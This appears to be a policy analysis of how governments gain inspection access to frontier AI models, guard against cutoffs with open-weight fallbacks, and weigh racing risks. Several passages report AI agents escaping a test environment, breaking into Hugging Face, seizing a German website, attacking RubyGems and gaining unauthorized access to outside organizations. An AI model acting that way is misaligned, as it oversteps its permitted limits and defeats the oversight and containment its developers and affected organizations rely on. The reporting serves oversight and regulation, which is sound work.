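In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski blame OpenAI's decision to reduce the safeguards and its failure to isolate the environment. They think regulators pay too little attention to how companies deploy and contain their models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post, according to 高 (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

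Anyone can study an open-weight model without the developer's permission. Researchers can strip out its safeguards, examine its internal workings and repeat a test as often as they like. But they can do this only after the weights are public, by which time nobody can recall the copies.

Inspecting open-weight models is the only kind of inspection for which a government needs its own chips, and it does not need many. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes, or the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips, not counting the memory needed to handle requests. The hardware would cost about $1.5 million at the $33,000 per chip that Malagon and colleagues assumed, plus 30 percent for other hardware. An institute would want several copies to run tests in parallel, but even ten would cost far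 less than a gigafactory.

### Inside a data center

A government can make the operator of a data center on its territory verify customers' identities, record how many chips each customer uses, report very large jobs and, in an emergency, switch the machines off. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed rules that would have required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those training large models.

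Such records might show that an unknown company had rented 20,000 chips for three months, which would be worth investigating. Electricity use offers a rough check, since 20,000 chips would draw about 40 megawatts at the Abilene site's rate. But neither shows what the model can do. A model that helps design vaccines could leave the same billing records as one that helps design pathogens. The operator may not know either, because it rents out machines and the customer can encrypt its work. An official with a copy of the weights would still have to run the same tests as an AI safety institute to find out.

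Machines in a middle power usually run finished models for customers, so inspecting them would also miss most frontier training and early testing, which developers do in the United States or China. An inspector at a Frankfurt data center that served ChatGPT would not have seen the escape from OpenAI's test environment. Lehdonvirta is right that a host can enforce compliance in the sense that it can stop a model from running on its territory, but it can't stop the model from running elsewhere.

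The EU has the clearest legal route to inspecting frontier models, whether or not it hosts them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on July 20, 2026, sets out what the European Commission may demand when it evaluates a general-purpose model, including source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and any level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company turn off logs that would reveal what the evaluators looked at.

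These duties fall on the company that provides the model, and the article on access does not limit them to machines in Europe. A developer must give the same access whether it runs its model in Texas or Bavaria. The hosting location might still matter if a company refused, because European courts and police have authority over a building in Bavaria.

### Britain's voluntary access

In 2023, Britain put £100 million into an AI taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute that November and later the AI Security Institute. At the Bletchley Park summit the same month, leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to work together on testing. That November, their institutes published a joint evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release.

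The institute's access has since grown. In 2026, Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to give both the British institute and its American counterpart models to test before release, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. The companies get a free expert check that carries more weight with the public than their own. The institute started with £100 million, about 1 percent of the public money planned for the EU's gigafactories.

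Computing power does not explain this access, because the government promised a large expansion in public research computing in June 2025, well after testing had begun. The institute uses British supercomputers for its research, but its main attraction was its staff, many of whom came from AI companies and leading universities. Britain also had a close intelligence alliance with the United States and Google DeepMind's headquarters in London, so other governments might not gain the same access by hiring alone.

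The institute's access lasts only as long as companies agree to it. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after agents had crossed boundaries during cybersecurity evaluations, AI minister Kanishka Narayan defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out a law. A law could specify how early testers get a model and which version they get. It could also damage the institute's relationship with companies, which works because they see it as a partner, and a company could skip the British market more easily than the European one.

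An agreement with a company does not bind the American government either. The June directive covered every foreign person, so a foreign government's testers had no better legal claim to Mythos than a private customer did.

### The EU's legal access

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms such as biological attacks or loss of control.

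The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet these duties. A company that signs its safety chapter must send the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a Safety and Security Model Report before releasing a model that may pose systemic risks. According to the law firm BCLP, signatories must report an incident within two days if a model has caused serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The CSET researchers judged that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

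As of May 2026, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the Code, but Meta had not (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information and have to answer them in more detail.

The EU therefore has a legal right to documents that Britain can only request, but it doesn't routinely test models before release. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the documents it has requested are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. A European test is likely to follow a concern about a particular model, whereas British testers can examine a model before any concern arises.

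The Commission has few people to test frontier models. The responsible unit had 36 people just before its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The think tank Pour Demain has recommended that the EU have at least 160 people supervising these models by 2030 (cited in Christoph). The Commission can appoint outside evaluators, including members of its panel of 60 independent experts, but few people anywhere are qualified to test a frontier model.

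### What caused the delays

The best-known delay to the AI Act mostly did not affect frontier models. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and medical devices, until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026, as planned. The Code appeared in July 2025, about two months late.

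Competitiveness was part of the reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The Commission's proposal tied the delay to unfinished technical standards, which were a real problem for companies that had to comply. But in July 2025 dozens of European companies, including ASML and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause because they feared the rules would hold Europe back. They also wanted the pause to cover general-purpose models, which the Commission did not grant.

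Sovereignty seems to have mattered less as an argument, but Mistral's signature shows how it could work against inspection. A government that wants its own frontier developer has a reason to keep the rules for that developer lenient.

### Enforcement since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 providers, most of which had not yet had informal contact with the office (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

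In early September the Commission said OpenAI had reported a May incident in which thousands of the company's agents allegedly ignored instructions and took over a German website (The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026)). The Commission would not say when it received the report, which matters because the Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

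OpenAI's agents also attacked the software library RubyGems, and the company filed no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

On September 11, a Commission spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in and to Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The office acted because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report.

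Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers these incidents. It regulates providers that place models on the EU market, and some of the incidents happened during internal testing. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may still cover models a company never releases. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but warns that future incidents may fall outside the rules.

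As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not yet fined a developer of general-purpose models or forced one to hand over a model for evaluation. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) still found in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decided what, when and how to report.

The EU's most visible gain in access came through negotiation. Anthropic gave ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos 5 in September, and OpenAI had already provided its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). Anthropic granted access five weeks after the Commission's new powers took effect, which may have helped, but also more than two months after Washington lifted its controls. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reported that ENISA still had no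 access to the newer Mythos 5.1.

### Everyone else

Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and India have all set up AI safety institutes, but there is little public evidence that any of them regularly tests frontier models before release. Most of their visible work has been on methods and on models that anyone can download. In one joint exercise, institutes from several countries, including Singapore, Japan, Canada and South Korea, tested the safeguards of two open-weight models in ten languages, which they could do without the developers' consent. Testing in several languages was useful because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language.

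| Government | Main access for inspection | Start | What it rests on | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Tests of unreleased models | 2023–24 | Expertise, American alliance | Voluntary, with a law possible |
| EU | Documents, incident reports, power to demand a model | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | Law, market size | Requests sent, no known forced evaluation |
| Japan | Cooperation with Anthropic, joint tests of open models | Institute in February 2024; Anthropic memorandum in October 2025 | Expertise, alliance | Voluntary |
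| South Korea | Safety reports on the largest models, joint tests of open models | Institute in November 2024; law in January 2026 | Law, expertise | Grace period on fines |
| Singapore | Joint tests of open models | Institute in May 2024 | Expertise, neutrality | Voluntary |
| Canada | Joint tests of open models | Institute in November 2024 | Expertise, alliance | Voluntary |
| India | Institute's own research | Institute announced in January 2025 | Little established so far | Early stage |

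South Korea has a law on frontier AI but little leverage to enforce it. Its AI Basic Act requires developers of the very largest models to assess their risks and report the results to the government. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The EU can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, which for Google's parent, Alphabet, would exceed €9 billion. South Korea's market is also smaller than the EU's, so a threat to exclude a company from it carries less weight.

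Japan's memorandum with Anthropic commits the two sides to work together on evaluation. It does not give Tokyo a right to see unreleased models.

### Washington sees models first

In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of the British institute, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Together with earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, these give the US government early access to models from five major developers. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers also supply versions with reduced safeguards.

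An executive order in June went further, calling for a voluntary framework that would let the government see leading models up to 30 days before release, according to an October article in the legal publication Lawfare. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose directive that month led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone, so a company would hesitate to refuse access. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* notes that CAISI renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives. The British institute can offer companies expertise but has no comparable power over them.

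None of these arrangements is known to require Washington to tell allies what it finds. Britain has its own agreements with the same companies, which partly protect it from being left uninformed. Its institute also works directly with CAISI, and in July the two published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 that compared it with leading American models on which the testers had disabled the developers' safeguards. Other governments mostly have to rely on what the two institutes publish.

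An international network of institutes, including those of the EU, Japan and South Korea, is developing shared evaluation methods. These will help the institutes test a model well once they have it, but won't give them access to one. In Seoul, their delegates asked for earlier information from Washington, which suggests that they know this.

### Compute, staff or law

Staff and law explain government access to frontier models better than domestic compute does. Britain had access before it had much public compute, and the EU wrote rules that bind American developers while holding less than 5 percent of the world's AI compute. The United Arab Emirates hosts a Stargate site and India has tens of thousands of government-backed GPUs, but neither is known to test American models before release. Staff and law also seem to complement each other. British testers see models early but can't compel developers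 to give them access, while the EU's AI Office has that power but few people to use what it gets.

This evidence comes from a handful of countries that differ in many ways, and governments may have private arrangements. System cards, the reports on testing that companies usually publish when they release a frontier model, could provide better evidence. They often name the outside testers. Researchers could record which governments' institutes tested each model, how many days before release they started, and whether they had a version with reduced safeguards.

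South Korea would be a good country to watch because Nvidia has promised it GPUs. If its institute started getting unreleased models soon after those chips came online, without new staff or tougher penalties, that would be evidence that compute helps a government get access. If access came only after the institute hired more testers or the fines began, staff or law would be the better explanation. A country such as Canada could serve as a comparison if it expanded its institute but not its data centers.

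Contracts would be better evidence than the timing of access, because a developer might promise early testing in exchange for a site, cheap power or a quick grid connection. The clearest evidence that hosting a data center can secure inspection would be a hosting agreement that gave the host country's institute several weeks with each new model. The evidence would be stronger still if a neighboring country with an equally good institute but no site to offer had asked for the same access and failed to get it.

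## Does sovereignty protect a country against being cut off?

A country can lose access to AI in several ways. A foreign government can order a developer to withdraw a model, as Washington did in June 2026. A supplier can end a service. Chip deliveries can stop. A missile or a fire can destroy a data center and the data in it. The usual sovereignty measures help with only some of these threats.

| Threat | Domestic data centers | Data stored at home | A domestic model or stored open weights |
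|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign government withdraws a model | Only if there is another model to run | No help | Yes, at lower quality, with machines to run it |
| A supplier ends a service | Yes, if a domestic company operates them | Only if the customer can open the data without the supplier | Yes, for AI services |
| Chips stop arriving | For a few years | No help | Only while the existing chips last |
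| An attack or accident destroys a data center | Only if others have room to spare | Harmful if the law bans copies abroad | Only if copies exist elsewhere |

The June 2026 cutoff was an example of the first threat. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that companies using Fable through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time as Anthropic's direct customers, because the order applied to the model's supplier regardless of who ran the servers. A ministry with its own data center would have kept its machines but still lost Fable.

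A supplier can also cut off a customer without any order about AI. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Storing its files on a server in Mumbai would have helped Nayara only if it could open them without Microsoft. A supplier's financial trouble could also interrupt service. Woodward and Rogoyski think the leading AI labs are fragile because they borrow far ahead of their earnings, though they expect another company would probably buy a lab that failed.

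A chip embargo takes effect slowly, so hospitals and ministries notice little at first. Building more data centers doesn't protect a country against an embargo, since they run on the same imported chips.

### A layered defense

In August 2026, Woodward and Rogoyski, who work on cybersecurity and AI at the University of Surrey, advised the governments of dependent countries to give up on owning frontier AI and instead "arrange never to be helpless".

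The outermost layer is diplomatic. Governments would negotiate standing agreements with producer countries, like those that protect energy supplies. The agreements would include published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if access fails. Satellite navigation suggests that allies may not fully rely on such promises. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite having been an American ally for decades.

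The next layer is ordinary business planning. Operators of critical services would use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback. They would ask for notice periods in their contracts and regularly practice switching. Practice is cheap but easy to neglect. A hospital that has never switched to its fallback may discover on the day of a cutoff that its software, prompts and staff habits all fit the old model.

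These two layers can conflict. The only producer countries at the frontier are the United States and China, and Washington has made limits on cooperation with China a condition of its partnership with the United Arab Emirates. A government may have to give up its Chinese supplier to keep an American guarantee.

The third layer is running models domestically. Woodward and Rogoyski give order-of-magnitude estimates of the cost: tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for machines to serve government and critical infrastructure, single-digit millions to adapt an open-weight model to a national language, and tens of millions a year for staff who can test and operate models. Small countries could share the machines, but every country would have to keep training people.

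The AI-run attacks seen so far mostly exploited old weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords. Woodward and Rogoyski think that for a country short of money, fixing these basic security problems almost certainly gives more protection today than training a model would.

Britain has followed much of this plan. Its public AI computing capacity grew about tenfold in the year after January 2025, and a consortium of British firms is training an open-weight national model. But its main public machine, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Britain can now run and test models, but keeping access to the best American ones still depends on diplomacy.

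### How good is the substitute?

The plan depends on how much a country loses when it switches to an open-weight model. In July 2026 the British and American testing institutes measured this loss for hacking skills, where the June cutoff mattered most. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was about to become the most capable model that anyone could download.

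One test asked Kimi K3 to write a working attack for each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It scored 32 percent, including credit for partial progress, compared with 24 percent for the previous open-weight leader, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the step that gives an attacker control. The best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

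In another test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten tries, while the two strongest closed models finished it six and seven times. The network was easier to attack than a well-run real one because it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

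These results overstate what an ordinary customer would lose, because the closed models on sale have safeguards that the institutes had switched off. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A power company testing its own network might therefore find that the open model attempts work that a closed one refuses. However, UK AISI and CAISI call the assessment preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall score is based on the browser test alone.

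Researchers often measure the gap between open and closed models by how long ago the best closed model was as good as today's best open one. Estimates range from two to ten months. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found open models four to seven months behind on hacking in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the hacking gap at six to seven months in October, when GLM-5.3 was the leading open model. It puts the gap in general ability at an average of four months in the first part of the year. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) instead found a smaller gap on hacking than overall. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model about four months older on hacking and one about six months older overall.

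The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. The larger gap is probably more relevant to a ministry, because its own paperwork is more like a private test.

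The newest open models look better. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that its score on a general index matched a closed model released 64 days earlier. The lag was 95 days for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model. Each new closed release reopens the gap, and by December 3 Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. On Agent Arena, which ranks models by how real users' tasks turn out, Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among open models but thirteenth overall, according to 问舟 (2026) in the Chinese technology outlet IT之家.

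By Raschka's figures, a country shut out of Fable 5 would have waited at most 148 days for an open equivalent, much longer than the June cutoff lasted. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, and the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro later scored above it. An open model can keep services running at a lower standard during a short cutoff. During a long one, open models would catch up with the model the country had lost, but the frontier would have advanced by then.

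Cyberdefense is the hardest use to cover. Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before releasing it (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Defenders need the same skill to judge whether a flaw is dangerous, so this sensible precaution makes the fallback worse. Woodward and Rogoyski note that much defensive work, such as sorting alerts and deciding which patches to install first, does not need a frontier model.

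### Who could take the substitute away?

Nobody can switch off weights stored on a ministry's own disks, but access to later models is less certain. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that China could restrict its companies' future releases, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. In July 2026 there were also reports that Washington might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models. A group speaking for 179 founders and member companies argued for safeguards tied to how people use a model instead of limits on publishing it. Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban and decided against it.

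Under a ban, both the closed models and the open ones that foreign governments meant to fall back on would have been subject to American decisions. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to download the weights and keep them, because a website that distributes models can close as easily as a paid service. Governments also need the hardware to run the models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* is as large as Kimi K3, for which Moonshot recommended systems of 64 or more AI chips. The US government could in principle use export licenses to attach conditions to the chips too.

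Woodward and Rogoyski answer several objections to their plan. One is that export controls on software always fail, as American controls on encryption did in the 1990s. They agree that controls leak, but say a country locked out for months while AI improves quickly would still suffer. Another objection is that AI's hacking ability may level off, which would make an older model good enough for longer. They reply that planning on a plateau would be imprudent, because the best public models had improved sixfold in eighteen months on a British government test. The Kimi K3 results fit either view, since the model failed all of the hardest browser tasks but completed a network attack that only closed models had managed before.

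The objection that June 2026 was a one-off is harder to answer. Washington reversed itself within weeks, and American labs earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse powers, and they point to reports that other developers have accepted government approval of customers for their strongest models, but they concede that they are generalizing from a single case. Still, a country needs much less certainty about another cutoff to justify a fallback that costs tens of millions than to justify a frontier lab.

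### Data that cannot leave

Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers in March 2026 were a test of laws that keep data in the country. Fortune (2026) reported that the strikes forced all three sites offline and interrupted banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the Gulf. Amazon moved what work it could to other regions. Later that month, it reported more disruption in Bahrain after further drone activity, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026).

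Some customers could not legally move their data abroad. The Emirates requires banks to store and process sensitive data in the country, and Dubai's health authority bans sending personal health records abroad unless a legal exemption applies and the authority approves, according to the law firm Hadef & Partners. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes customers who had to put up with the outage because they could not move their data to a working region. The central bank was the first to relax its rules. About a week after Amazon confirmed the strikes, Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026) reported that the central bank was temporarily letting banks use foreign data centers.

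On September 15 Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three Emirati zones, which are separate groups of data centers. Data held only in its Bahrain region is also lost. The damage there reached several zones at once and exceeded what Amazon's backup arrangements were designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). A company that used only Amazon in Bahrain and could not copy its records out of the country would have lost all of them.

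Ukraine's law kept government bodies from storing data in the public cloud until parliament amended it on February 17, 2022, a week before Russia invaded. Ministries then copied their records to data centers elsewhere in Europe, with help from American cloud companies. Microsoft, one of those companies, reported that an early Russian cruise missile attack targeted a government data center, and that the state kept working because it had already dispersed its systems.

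In September 2025, a battery fire at a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea, took more than 600 government systems offline. It also destroyed the online drive where many civil servants kept their work files, about 858 terabytes with no backup elsewhere. The loss had nothing to do with war or localization law, and a copy in another Korean city would have saved the files. But a country under missile attack may have no safe place at home for a copy, and Bahrain is smaller than many cities.

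Keeping data at home makes it harder for a foreign court or company to reach, while keeping it abroad protects it from a war at home. A government can get both protections by requiring one copy at home and allowing an encrypted copy in a friendly country. Estonia keeps backups of important state records in Luxembourg, in a data center that Luxembourg treats much like an embassy. As with the economic cost, the harm comes from banning transfers, not from requiring a local copy.

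A backup abroad protects records but does not keep a service running. For that, a bank also needs machines abroad that can take over its work, and advance permission to use them in an emergency. Emirati banks had to wait for permission while their systems were down.

### What the insurance is worth

Protection against a cutoff is a kind of insurance, so a simple test applies. A program pays for itself if

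yearly chance of a cutoff × loss while cut off × share of the loss averted > yearly cost

If a $2 trillion economy lost 0.5 percent of its output while it was cut off, a 19-day cutoff like June's would cost $2 trillion × 0.005 × 19/365, or about $0.5 billion, and a year-long cutoff would cost $10 billion. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured what a country loses. The loss is only the difference between the missing model and the next best one, so 0.5 percent is surely too high for June 2026, when every other model stayed on sale.

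Suppose the government buys twenty 64-chip systems as a fallback for ministries, hospitals and power companies. Each system can run a model the size of Kimi K3. At about $22,000 per chip per year for hardware, building and electricity, the 1,280 chips cost $28 million a year. Staff and maintenance might bring that to $50 million. If these users bear a fifth of the national loss from a cutoff and the fallback prevents half of their share, the program averts a tenth of the total, or about $50 million in a 19-day cutoff and $1 billion in a year-long one.

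If the program protected only against short cutoffs, it would break even only if one came every year. If it protected only against year-long cutoffs, a 5 percent yearly chance of one would justify it. Since the same machines cover both, a short cutoff every four years and a 4 percent yearly chance of a long one would also be enough. Most of the value comes from protection against long cutoffs, which are rare and whose probability nobody knows.

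Bigger programs are harder to justify by the same test. A gigafactory with €4 billion of computing equipment loses about €1 billion ($1.1 billion) a year to depreciation. Even if it averted half the loss from a year-long cutoff, the yearly chance of a cutoff would have to be about 23 percent for the gigafactory to be worth its cost as insurance alone. If paying customers covered 80 percent of the cost in normal years, that threshold would fall below 5 percent. The case for a gigafactory as insurance therefore depends mostly on how much of its cost customers would cover.

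Leicht's joint frontier lab would cost about $125 billion a year. Its core members, the EU, Canada and Australia, have a combined annual output of roughly $25 trillion. If a year without frontier AI reduced that output by 0.5 percent, they would lose $125 billion, the same as the lab's annual cost. The lab would then break even only if the cutoff were permanent and the lab made up the entire loss. If the chance of a cutoff were 10 percent a year and the lab averted half the loss, a cutoff would have to reduce annual output by 10 percent for the lab to break even. Supporting the lab is reasonable for someone who expects AI to become that important, but otherwise the fallback is the better choice.

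Data localization does worst. A rule requiring local storage would cost this economy about $2 billion a year by the OECD and WTO's estimate, forty times as much as the fallback, and would avert none of the losses if a foreign government withdrew a model. It may still be worth having for other reasons, such as giving tax inspectors quick access to accounts.

The calculation leaves out several factors that could matter more than those it includes. Cutoffs are most likely in a crisis, when a country also faces more cyberattacks, and a hospital shutdown causes deaths as well as lost output. The first days could be the worst, so losses may not grow steadily with time. Dependence on AI is also growing, so 0.5 percent may soon be too low. A working fallback may make a cutoff less likely, since there is less to gain from imposing one. Companies such as banks also have strong reasons to pay for their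 own backups, so public money does the most good where users can't pay or where a failure would harm others, as with hospitals and the power grid.

*Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025), a personal paper by two Accenture researchers, presents a formal model in which a government divides a budget among data, computing power, models and "norms", meaning AI that fits local languages and values. Each extra dollar spent in an area brings less benefit than the one before. Control over models also depends on data and computing power multiplied together, so chips add little to it in a country with poor data. In the model, the government should spend until the last dollar in each area brings the same benefit.

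The government also chooses how open to be to foreign technology, on a scale O from 0 to 1. It maximizes

W = αS + (1 − α) g ln(1 + kO) − λpO

Here S is the sovereignty that the budget buys, and α is how much the government cares about it. The middle term is the benefit of openness, which g and k scale and which grows more slowly as openness rises. The last term is the cost of exposure, where p is the cost of each step toward openness and λ is how much the government minds the risk. Setting the slope with respect to O to zero gives the best level of openness:

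O = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

Spending on computing power does not appear in this result. In the model, a domestic data center is valuable because the government wants sovereignty, and it does not reduce the harm from depending on foreigners. The insurance test assumes the opposite, that the data center is worth only the harm it averts. Real data centers earn money in normal years and reduce the harm in bad ones.

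A country can combine the two approaches. If a fallback averts a share s of the harm from exposure, that harm falls from λpO to λp(1 − s)O, and the best level of openness rises. Suppose the first term in the result above is 0.6 and 1/k is 0.2, so that the best level is 0.4. A fallback that averts a quarter of the harm raises the first term to 0.8 and the best level to 0.6. It therefore makes sense for a country to buy more foreign AI if it can run its own substitute.

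## Do sovereignty programs raise or lower the risks of frontier AI?

A sovereign program can be good insurance for the country that funds it and also change the risk of disaster for everyone else. It could raise that risk by adding a competitor to the race, spreading dangerous models or absorbing money that safety testers need, or lower it by giving safety researchers computers that no AI company controls. So far these programs have had little effect in either direction, mainly because their models are well behind the frontier. Britain is a partial exception because some of its public computing power reaches safety researchers.

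### Another lab in the race

A lab that rushes bears only part of the risk it creates. The economist Gan (2026) models this problem in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Several equal labs decide how much of their compute to spend on making models more capable during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts. Getting there earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all of them stood to gain.

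| Labs | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Modeled chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 75 percent for three labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the rest of the model around it, so these probabilities are not forecasts. The pattern is more informative than the numbers, but it also depends on an assumption. Gan fixes the total danger at a given speed and divides it among the labs, so a fourth lab leaves each one responsible for a smaller share and more willing to hurry. When Gan instead assumes that each new lab adds its own danger in full, a fourth lab need not make the others hurry, but total risk still rises because one more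 lab is taking chances.

The model also assumes that the newcomer is as good as the others. Under Gan's formula, a fourth lab that trailed three level leaders by a year would have a 12 percent chance of winning the prize instead of 25 percent. Each leader's reward for arriving a month sooner would change by less than 1 percent, so a weak competitor gives the leaders almost no new reason to rush.

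The competitor itself may be a greater worry. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), more than 300 people played a repeated two-player game. Each round, players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but raised their chance of a costly setback. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so or when they were behind.

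The evidence that falling behind leads players to cut corners is weak. The effect was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis, and the experiment was designed to test other ideas, which the data did not support. A setback in the experiment also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. Still, a state-backed lab would start behind and face political pressure to catch up, and the players cut corners under those conditions.

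### How far behind sovereign models are

No developer based in a middle power had trained a model with 10²⁶ operations by the end of July 2026, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. A California law uses that threshold to define frontier AI. By outside estimates, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere were both below it. National models are further below. Malagon and colleagues estimate that a model the size of South Korea's A.X K1 takes about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Even if the true figure were three times as high, it would be less than a tenth of the California threshold.

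South Korea's models are the strongest test of the racing argument, because they are the best that any middle power's national program has produced. The top Korean model, Motif 3, scored 47 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index in August, while the leading American models scored 61 to 63 (Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026)). The program aimed for 95 percent of frontier performance, which would have required a score above 57. The other three teams scored 42, 35 and 31, according to Edaily, which also reports that Artificial Analysis partly credited public investment for South Korea's progress. Public money can narrow the gap with the leading models, but it has not come close to closing it.

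The government then dropped Motif from the competition. Its model scored highest of the four on the index but did poorly with the users who tried it, whose ratings counted for 25 of the 100 points. A government racing for the frontier would be unlikely to eliminate its most capable team.

That may change. On the day of the announcement, the vice minister in charge said support was growing for replacing the contest with an effort to build a model comparable to the leading ones. The ministry is considering giving its chips to a single developer instead of dividing them. The racing argument would apply better to such a project than to anything a middle power has built so far.

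### A joint lab could add a racer or remove one

Leicht's hypothetical joint lab would have about as much compute as a major American lab, so if it worked, the racing argument would apply to it in full. EFAI, the European lab that governments have agreed to build, will have far too few chips for the argument to apply fully.

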